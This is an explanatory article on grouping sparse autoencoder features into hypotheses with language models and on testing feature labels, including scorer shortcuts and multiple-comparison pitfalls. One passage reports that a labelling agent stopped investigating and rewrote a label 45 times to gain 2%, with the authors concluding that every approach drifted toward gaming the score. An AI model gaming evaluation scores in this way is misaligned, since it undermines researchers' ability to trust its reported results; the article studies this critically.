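# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into hypotheses with language models, and testing the results

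## What features, labels and hypotheses are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to a property of text that a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, citations in scientific papers or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers first applied SAEs to language models to study the models themselves, and several groups now also use them to study large collections of text. They select the features whose activity rises or falls with some outcome, then have a language model group related features and write a hypothesis about the texts. One such hypothesis is that an agent adopts an imperial persona more often as training continues.

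SAEs are attractive because researchers don't have to think of the property beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that SAEs have lost to simpler methods in large evaluations where the researcher already knew which concept to look for. On 113 classification tasks, for instance, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's raw activations. But Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are good at listing concepts that a researcher could not have specified, and so at revealing which of them are associated with the outcome.

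A hypothesis from such a list can fail in four ways, and evidence about one does not settle the others. Its label may misdescribe the feature. The feature's association with the outcome may be due to chance. The hypothesis may be true but not help people predict the outcome. Finally, the feature may not help cause the behaviour.

### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The list has 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two open models that *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tabulates. Each position in the list tends to be involved in many unrelated concepts, so reading positions individually reveals little. *Scaling Monosemanticity*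 (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes a longer list $z$ with $m$ numbers, one for each feature:

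$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad m \gg d$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of weights per feature. The encoder multiplies the activation by that row, adds an offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. What remains is the feature's activation value on that token, and researchers say that the feature "fires" when the value is above zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

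$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared difference measures the reconstruction error. Without it, the encoder could produce sparse codes that preserve nothing of the activation (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The sum is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Designers also have to control the length of the decoder's directions, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of SAEs from Google in which each feature has its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero, and the penalty counts the active features instead of summing their values.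 The paper calls the dictionary entries "latents" and keeps "feature" for the concepts that a model is supposed to represent, a distinction that most of the literature on hypotheses drops.

In *HalluSAE* (2026), the SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, 36.6 times the length of the activation, and about 31 of them fire on an average token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so there may be properties that no feature captures and that can never turn up as a hypothesis. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Others are near-duplicates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a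 warning from the makers of the first Gemma Scope suite that many entries probably overlap, so finding 30 million entries would not show that there are 30 million distinct features.

### From tokens to documents

Features have values on tokens, but outcomes such as reward, clicks or training step belong to whole documents. Someone has to turn thousands of token values into one number per document, a step known as pooling. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use four methods. Binary pooling records whether the feature fired at all, and the other three take the maximum, the mean or the sum of its values. The choice matters more than it may seem to. Take a transcript A of 100 tokens in which a feature fires twice, with values 4 and 6, and a transcript B of 1,000 tokens in which it fires 20 times with value 3:

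| Pooling | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 10 | 60 |

A has more of the property when measured by the maximum or the mean, but B has six times as much when measured by the sum. If an agent's transcripts grow longer during training, the sum rises for every feature that fires at a steady rate. The binary value and the maximum can also rise, because a longer text gives the feature more chances to fire.

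The SAE can belong to a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, which they call a reader model, and recorded which of its SAE's 65,536 features fired. They used this method to compare Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models, without needing access to their internals. Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation board game, and ran its transcripts through a Gemma model with an SAE of about 262,000 features. The same procedure also works on news headlines written by people.

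If a Gemma feature labeled "deception" fires on a message from Qwen3, then Gemma represents the message as having something to do with deception. We still don't know what Qwen3 computed while it wrote the message. Even a model's own features need careful interpretation. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

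### One feature, followed from activation to hypothesis

Suppose a hotel chain trains a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for them. The chain keeps 50 transcripts from each of 20 training steps, 1,000 in all. An analyst runs them through a reader model with an SAE of 262,000 features. The target variable, which is the outcome the analyst compares the features with, is the training step.

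In an invented example, feature 7,301 fires on "sincerely", "regret" and "inconvenience" in sentences such as "We sincerely regret the noise last night." The analyst follows Jiang and colleagues in giving a language model, the explainer, ten passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not. The explainer writes the label "formal apologies to a guest". A second model, the scorer, checks the label by using it to predict where the feature fires, in tests such as detection, fuzzing and simulation. Researchers call this process automated interpretation, or autointerp.

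Next, the analyst takes the feature's maximum over only the assistant's turns in each transcript and correlates it with the training step. A common measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is +1 if later transcripts always have higher values, −1 if they always have lower ones, and near 0 if there is no tendency either way. For feature 7,301 it is 0.12, a weak tendency to rise during training.

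Yan and colleagues found that single features were often neither interesting nor actionable, even when correctly labelled, and they had a language model group features that captured similar behaviour. In the hotel data, two more features also rise with training, "acknowledging a complaint" and "offering to make amends", and a language model groups all three under the label "contrite and formal tone". Adding a direction and a target variable turns this label into the hypothesis that the assistant's tone grows more contrite and formal as training goes on.

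To test the hypothesis, the analyst shows a judge (a person or a language model) pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asks which came later. The uplift is how much the judge's accuracy improves when given the hypothesis. For example, if the judge is right on 26 of 50 pairs without the hypothesis and 37 of 50 with it, the uplift is 22 percentage points.

### Four claims that can come apart

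An accurate label does not guarantee that a feature's association is real. Feature 7,301 may fire only on formal apologies, but its correlation of 0.12 may still be luck, and another 1,000 transcripts may show no drift. An association can also be real when the label is wrong. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily's earlier account of the reader-model project, describes a search for pairs of features that occur together in texts. Many candidate pairs came from a poor label, or from a single token that activated both features. The activations in such a pair occur together, but the concepts named in the labels may not.

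A label is "accurate" in a narrow sense if the concept it names is reliably present when the feature is active, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. A feature can have high specificity and still miss most instances of the concept. If feature 7,301 responds to "we sincerely regret" but not to "so sorry about that", its activity will rise when the assistant switches from the second phrase to the first, even if the number of apologies stays the same.

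An association can also be real without helping a judge. Suppose formal apologies go from 2% of the assistant's messages to 4%. With enough transcripts, the analyst can be confident of the increase, but most pairs of short passages contain no formal apology, so looking for one usually doesn't help the judge. Yan and colleagues found this problem in real data. The hypothesis that their agent switches into foreign languages raised the accuracy of language-model judges by 34 percentage points, but with human judges accuracy fell by 28 points. Several of the pairs in the human study had no foreign language in either passage.

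A hypothesis can also be useful without naming a cause. The judge may pick the later passage correctly because of its apologies, even though the reward depended on refunds and the apologies only appeared alongside them. If the chain then told the assistant never to apologise, its reward would not change. The reader model makes the causal claim harder to test, because feature 7,301 is not part of the assistant, and turning it up in the reader doesn't change what the assistant writes. The analyst has to intervene on the assistant's instructions, training or activations. Templeton and colleagues could intervene on features directly because their SAE belonged to the model under study, and they treat "changing the feature changes the behaviour" as a separate claim with its own experiments. Yan and colleagues describe causal relationships in their Diplomacy data as largely untested.

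### Chance findings among 262,000 features

A correlation of 0.12 between a feature and the training step could be luck. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the feature has nothing to do with the training step. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means accepting that a test of a feature with no real effect will give a false positive one time in twenty.

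A correlation of 0.12 across 1,000 independent transcripts has a p-value of roughly 0.00015. If the analyst had chosen feature 7,301 before looking at the data, that would be strong evidence that the feature is related to the training step. But the analyst found it by searching 262,000 features, and even if none were related to the training step, about 40 would show a correlation at least that far from zero. At the usual threshold of 0.05, we would expect 262,000 × 0.05, or about 13,000, false positives. The number would be somewhat lower if some features never fire in the transcripts, and higher if the analyst tries several scores per feature. Yan and colleagues compute eight, using four kinds of pooling and two measures of correlation.

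Grouping does not remove accidental findings and may disguise them. Near-duplicate features rise and fall together, so they tend to produce the same findings, whether real or accidental. A language model given 13,000 accidental findings will therefore easily find themes among them. In the hotel example, the three apology features could reflect a single accidental finding that the analyst counted three times.

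Two error rates describe a set of tests as a whole. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. For $k$ independent tests with no real effects, at a threshold of 0.05, it is $1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives values of 5% for one test, about 23% for five and 40% for ten. With 262,000 tests, at least one false positive is practically certain. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Suppose 300 of the 262,000 features really change with training and the tests detect 240 of them. At the same 0.05 threshold, the other 261,700 features produce about 13,085 false positives, so about 98% of the significant results are false. Correction procedures lower either rate by requiring stronger evidence for each feature.

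Another protection is to test the hypothesis on held-out data, which the analyst has not used to choose, label or group the features under test. The hotel analyst could set aside 300 transcripts at the start, develop the hypothesis about contrite tone on the other 700, and then run a single test on the 300. The result would need no correction for the search through 262,000 features. This protects against luck within one source of data, but not against a change of source. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise machine-written text, and scored them on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. With features from a model that they had fine-tuned for the task, the classifier scored 99.5 on held-out text like its training data and 83.1 on a test set that differed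 from it. With features from the same model before fine-tuning, the score fell only from 97.1 to 94.2.

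## How a language model labels a feature, and how the label is scored

A test on held-out transcripts can confirm that feature 7,301 rises during training, but not that it responds to formal apologies. Nobody can read enough passages to label 262,000 features by hand, so the analyst depends on the explainer's label, and the scorer's test of that label, to learn what the feature responds to.

### From neurons to millions of features

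Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the method for neurons, the individual units of a network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and write a label describing what the passages had in common. They scored the label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on each token. They did this for every neuron in GPT-2. In OpenAI's summary, they acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

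Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the same labels against a stricter standard, which requires a neuron to fire on every text that refers to the named concept and on no others. Even the labels given the highest confidence had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the model used them to represent the named concept in its computation.

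Part of the trouble was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers soon applied the method to SAE features, which tend to be more specific. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline to do this. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, publishes the code as a library called delphi. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up features and their labels, runs a modified copy of delphi's predecessor.

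Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through each model, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded where every feature fired. For each feature, they then took 40 passages of 32 tokens, emphasised the tokens on which it fired, listed the activation values underneath, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description. They put the cost of labelling a million features this way at $200. A scorer then tested each label.

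The sample limits what the explainer can learn. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, about 15% never fired in those 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On another corpus, closer to the text used to train the SAE, only 1% never fired. A feature that matters in hotel transcripts may therefore have few examples in a general corpus, or unrepresentative ones. Paulo and colleagues also expected their method to do badly on features that stay active over long stretches of text, because 32-token passages show too little of the context. For example, an assistant's gradual loss of patience over a long conversation would be hard to recognise from passages that short.

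### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts an activation value for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true values $a_t$ and the predicted values $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here is an invented prediction for feature 7,301, made from the label "formal apologies to a guest":

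| Token | We | sincerely | regret | the | noise | last | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted value | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 2. The sum in the numerator is 62, and the two sums of squares are 72 and 66, so $r = 62/\sqrt{72 \times 66} \approx 0.90$. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions. A real test pools tokens from many passages, usually a mix of those where the feature is most active and others drawn at random.

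Paulo and colleagues object that simulation mostly tests the wrong thing. Any one feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of passages, so a good label should above all help someone distinguish the passages where the feature fires from the rest. Simulation is also expensive. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, cites estimates of $3,600 to simulate 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with $588 for detection, the simplest alternative.

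In detection, the scorer reads the label and a passage, and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Fuzzing is similar, except that some tokens in the passage carry marks and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common score for both is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating items accepted} + \text{share of other items rejected}\right)$$

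Suppose that feature 7,301 fires on "regret" only in apologies, but the explainer has labeled it "the word 'regret'". The test has ten passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't. Four of the non-activating passages contain sentences like "I regret never learning French." In detection, the scorer accepts all ten activating passages but also those four, so the balanced accuracy is ½(10/10 + 6/10) = 0.80. In fuzzing, the software marks random tokens in the non-activating passages, and a mark falls on "regret" in only one of them. The scorer rejects the other nine, so the balanced accuracy is ½(10/10 + 9/10) = 0.95. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests because a label that names the right token but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

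Balanced accuracy is useful when there are more passages of one kind than the other. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs have 20 activating passages and five others. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Some features are hard to label from the passages on which they fire, because they relate more to what the model will write next. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages on which it fires have no simple property in common. Its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed another test for such features, called intervention scoring, in which the researcher turns the feature up while the model writes and measures whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess. When a reader model processes text written by someone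 else, a feature like this may fire where the model predicts a word about reputation, whether or not one follows.

### Passing the test without reading the label

These scores are informative only if a scorer can't do well without the label. Chen checked this by applying simple rules that used neither the label nor the words of the passage to the same items that language models had scored.

The main data were Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs for an SAE on GPT-2 small, an early open model. Chen drew 500 features at random, which had 1,001 runs between them, almost all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The runs' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked scored 0.979.

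The rule works because of how the software cuts and marks the passages. Each activating passage is a window of 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest, and in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, the centre. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's highest, which almost always includes the centre. Passages where the feature is inactive have no peak, so the software picks tokens to mark with a random number generator. But it resets the generator to the same starting value each time, so for a given feature the marks fall on the same positions in every inactive passage, and these almost never include the centre.

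The number of marks distinguishes silent from activating passages nearly as well. Silent passages average 3.6 marks and activating passages 1.9, because the software uses a looser definition of an active token when it sets the number of marks for a silent passage. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

Chen found related cues in other pipelines:

| Items | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language model's score |
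|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Centre token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Current delphi fuzzing, items built by Chen | Position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | No stored runs |
| OpenAI's neuron simulations (correlation) | Passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Neuronpedia had stopped centring the windows by then, and the centre rule scored just 0.552, but the difference in the number of marks remained. Delphi no longer centres its windows by default either, but it always marks position 24 of a silent passage, while only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Chen also noticed that delphi shows the explainer ten of the 50 passages it later tests each feature on, so part of the test isn't held out.

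OpenAI's simulation data contain a different cue. Each neuron's file lists the five passages with the highest activations first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else had a higher average correlation than GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used this cue, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. But the result shows that a scorer can get much of a simulation score by recognising which passages are active, without knowing which tokens the feature fires on.

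Chen gives a ceiling for every rule that uses only the marks. If $P_+$ is the distribution of marks on activating items and $P_-$ the distribution on the others, then

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If designers gave both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks, no such rule could do better than 0.5, on average. A scorer could then beat guessing only by using something besides the marks.

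The centre rule's score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens Neuronpedia marked. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks on silent passages were scattered at random, the centre rule's expected score would be 0.880. It would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't use positions, so its score of 0.969 doesn't depend on this part of the reconstruction.

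Scorers also may not use a cue that is present in the data. Among the first 50 features of the same SAE, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The three language models followed the rule on only one or two of the 16. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well (rank correlation of about 0.3), but that could happen if both do better on features that fire sharply on a few tokens.

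For someone choosing between features, it matters more whether the cues change the ranking. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, to simulate 49 features on two sets of passages. One set came from Neuronpedia, and the other was 64-token windows cut at random positions from ordinary web text. Jev's average correlation was 0.478 on the Neuronpedia passages and 0.331 on the web text, and it was lower on the web text for 44 of the 49 features. The sets also differed in passage length and in their share of activating passages, so the cues may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen's preregistered test did not show that the cues had reordered them, but with one scorer and 49 features, it couldn't rule out a partial reordering.

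A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label on its own, although comparing two features scored the same way may still be sound. Comparing scores from different pipelines is riskier. Chen cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that choices such as the corpus and which examples were sampled affected scores more than the SAE's architecture did. Others have found that labels can score well even when the underlying model has random weights.

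A scorer trained on cued data can learn to rely on the cues instead of the labels. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens fire. On features it hadn't seen, the model reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with labels and 0.438, or 83% of that, when trained without them. On natural windows, the version trained with labels fell to 0.193.

Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule next to every score, and running the scorer again with the labels shuffled between features. If the score barely falls, the scorer wasn't relying on the labels. Cutting natural windows at random positions removes the centre cue. Drawing the marks on silent passages from the same distribution as those on activating passages should remove the fuzzing cues, though Chen only derived this remedy and did not build it. Language models can pass the stricter test. On the natural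 windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. At least some of the labels therefore contain information about where their features fire.

### How labels go wrong

In a project for the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B by hand. They judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fired on tokens ending in "u". The researchers also replaced an 89-word label, which listed days of the week and markers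 of time ranges, with a 14-word description of temporal information in formal event announcements. The sample was small, with all 50 features from one layer, and the researchers used their own criteria, including that a label be brief.

Labels that are too broad are easy to mistake for good ones because they are true of every passage the explainer saw. *SAEExplainer*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a Gemma-2-9B feature that Neuronpedia labels "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about web page buttons, written to fit that label, didn't activate the feature, but a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. An analyst who used a label like this in a hypothesis would report that web development had become more common when only Dart had.

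Overly narrow labels often result from showing the explainer only the passages with the highest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that these passages tend to suggest one clear pattern, while the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. Paulo and colleagues report that labels written from the top passages alone are concise and fit those passages well, but miss much of what the feature responds to. They also report that sampling from every level of activation can give labels too vague to capture anything useful. Narrow labels are a bigger problem for hypotheses that use binary or sum pooling, because weak activations count towards both. A label could describe the strongest activations accurately even if the correlation with the target variable came mainly from the weaker ones.

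Some features have several meanings, so no single label is adequate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), describes a feature whose original label was about medical research. Another candidate label, "Coding snippets and equations", did about as well in their tests. If such a feature rises during training, the analyst can't tell from the label whether the medicine or the code is responsible.

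A label can also be correct while the feature misses part of the concept, as feature 7,301 would if it ignored "so sorry about that". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two features in Gemma-2-9B. One fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", because the other feature fires on that word instead. Each label looks fine on its own, and no score for a single label would reveal the gap.

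Some labels are wrong about what kind of thing a feature does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a label written from activating passages describes when a feature fires, not what changes in the model when it does. They used the model's weights to compute which output tokens each feature makes more likely. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only about a quarter of features favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "freeze" and "cold". That share depends on thresholds set at the median of one layer, and the remaining features may respond to context or affect the model's attention instead. But an explainer asked for a meaning will usually give one, even if the feature has no simple meaning. Liu and Deng checked their predictions for the features that did favour a coherent group by switching each feature off. In 88% to 100% of comparisons,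 this changed the score of the expected token more than switching off a matched feature did.

Kim and colleagues estimated how common these failures are across a whole SAE. They built a system in which researchers inspect some features and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest. Three experts used it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, each with labels from three language models. The categories included well explained, missed syntax (such as a shared prefix), missed context (such as a topic or tone), and noisy activation, where the passages have no coherent pattern to describe. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of features were finally classified as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. If those proportions are right, better explainers would not fix most bad labels, because most of the features with bad labels are noisy.

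The proportions are rough, however. Each expert assigned final categories to only 88 to 106 features by hand. The experts' own judgments had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement) against a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labelled with help from a language model. The classifier that extended those judgments to other features scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The experts agreed that noisy features were the main problem, and they often caught noisy features that scores alone missed. A baseline that relied on default score thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained. Its threshold for a good label was an average score of only 0.35, on tests where guessing would earn about 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have caught more.

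### Agents that test and revise labels

A researcher who doubts a label can test it by writing new sentences, some that should activate the feature and some that should not, and checking which ones do. In 2023, Bills and colleagues raised their labels' scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise the labels after seeing the neuron's response. Several groups have since built agents that run this kind of test repeatedly.

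Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, InterpAgent, starts from an ordinary label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs all 24 through the model, scores the label on seven measures, and uses the weakest results to propose a revision. In one case, the starting label was about knowledge and understanding of technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in discussions of technical problems.

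Each feature had one original label and four revised by the agent, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would score highest about 80% of the time by chance. A revised label scored highest for 79% of 300 features when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the revising, 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret these results as a consistent improvement over the original labels, but the Gemini and Claude results are about what we would expect with no improvement, and the GPT-4o mini result is worse. The French example shows that revision can help with particular features. To show that it helps on average, they would need to compare the original with a single revised label chosen in advance.

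SAEExplainer, by He and colleagues, is an explainer trained with activation feedback. The researchers insert a feature's direction into the explainer's activations, and first train it to imitate the labels on Neuronpedia. The explainer then proposes several labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each label, and the researchers run these through the original model and record the feature's highest activation on the texts for each label. They train the explainer to prefer the label with the higher value, and repeat the process once.

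The main test was whether texts that a second model wrote from a label activated the feature. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, SAEExplainer scored 46%, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAEExplainer scored highest in all six combinations of model and layer, but its scores ranged from 27% to 58%, so its labels often failed the test.

This test catches labels that are wrong or too broad, but it can pass labels that are too narrow. If a feature fires on all apologies, texts written from the label "apologies for noise at night" will activate it every time. Training on the same signal may lead the explainer to name one reliable trigger instead of the whole range. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-5's labels for a feature in Llama 3.1 8B described verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that description had no effect. SAEExplainer's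 label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written from it produced an activation about four times the highest that Neuronpedia had recorded. The new label is clearly better, but the test doesn't show whether the feature also fires on "hates" outside film titles.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for testing sentences, sampling weaker activations and turning the feature up while the model writes, all aimed at the failures they had found in delphi's labels. They then compared it with delphi on 27 features, and added labels by human interpretability researchers, who had used Neuronpedia to test prompts and intervene on the features:

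| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score uses a model that turns texts into vectors to measure whether the label is closer in meaning to the passages that activate the feature than to the other passages. The agent nearly matched delphi, and the experts did much worse than both on the two tests judged by a language model.

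Parkhamchuk and Payne don't think bad labels explain the experts' lower scores, because the experts wrote their labels to cover edge cases, set clear boundaries and describe effects on the output. For one feature, delphi's label was just "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added that the feature fires on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. Another expert's label scored below chance on both detection and fuzzing, even though it had held up when the researchers tested it by hand. On the embedding score, which doesn't require a model to apply the label, the experts were within two points of the others. This suggests that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying detailed labels, but confirming that would require a stronger scorer or people doing the same task.

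Parkhamchuk and Payne offer the comparison as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling. They suggest that many features may have no clean description, in which case no method could score much higher. The best scores do fall from about 92% for features that fire mostly on a single token to 77% for the most diffuse ones. But such a ceiling would limit the experts and delphi equally, so it doesn't explain why the experts scored 16 points lower. The experts' result fits better with the scoring method favoring labels that a language model can apply easily, whether or not they are the most accurate.

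The agent had a tool for intervening on features but rarely used it, because describing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the label's detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature it stopped investigating and rewrote the label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label. It outperformed both delphi and the agent. They concluded that every approach they tried had drifted towards gaming the score. An analyst who selects labels by score has the same problem, and can guard against this by testing the chosen label on new passages from the texts under study, including some that activate the feature only weakly.

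## HypotheSAEs and the use of single features as hypotheses

An analyst who can test a label on texts that weren't used to choose it doesn't have to rely on the label's score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method built around such a test. HypotheSAEs selects a few features that help to predict the target variable, has a language model label each one, and treats each label as a separate hypothesis instead of grouping the features.

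### One hypothesis about headlines, step by step

One of Movva and colleagues' datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that tested its headlines by showing each visitor one of several versions at random. They took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each test, which gave them about 14,000 pairs. The target variable is which headline in the pair had the higher click rate. They held out 4,400 pairs for the final evaluation and made sure none of those headlines appeared in the training data.

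The method starts from a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers for each headline. An SAE trained on embeddings gives each feature one value per text, so there are no token values to pool. For an embedding $e$, the feature values are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\bigr)$$

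The encoder first subtracts an offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, which makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary.

Movva and colleagues train a new SAE for each dataset, so the dictionary only has to cover the concepts in those texts. For the headlines, they combined an SAE of 256 features with one of 32. Their largest SAE, for US Congress speeches, had 4,096 features. Larger SAEs can give more specific hypotheses. For restaurant reviews, a small SAE might have one feature for any mention of prices, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices.

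Next comes the selection of features. For each pair, they subtract one headline's feature values from the other's and use the differences to predict the winner. They do this with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. For a numerical outcome, the lasso finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

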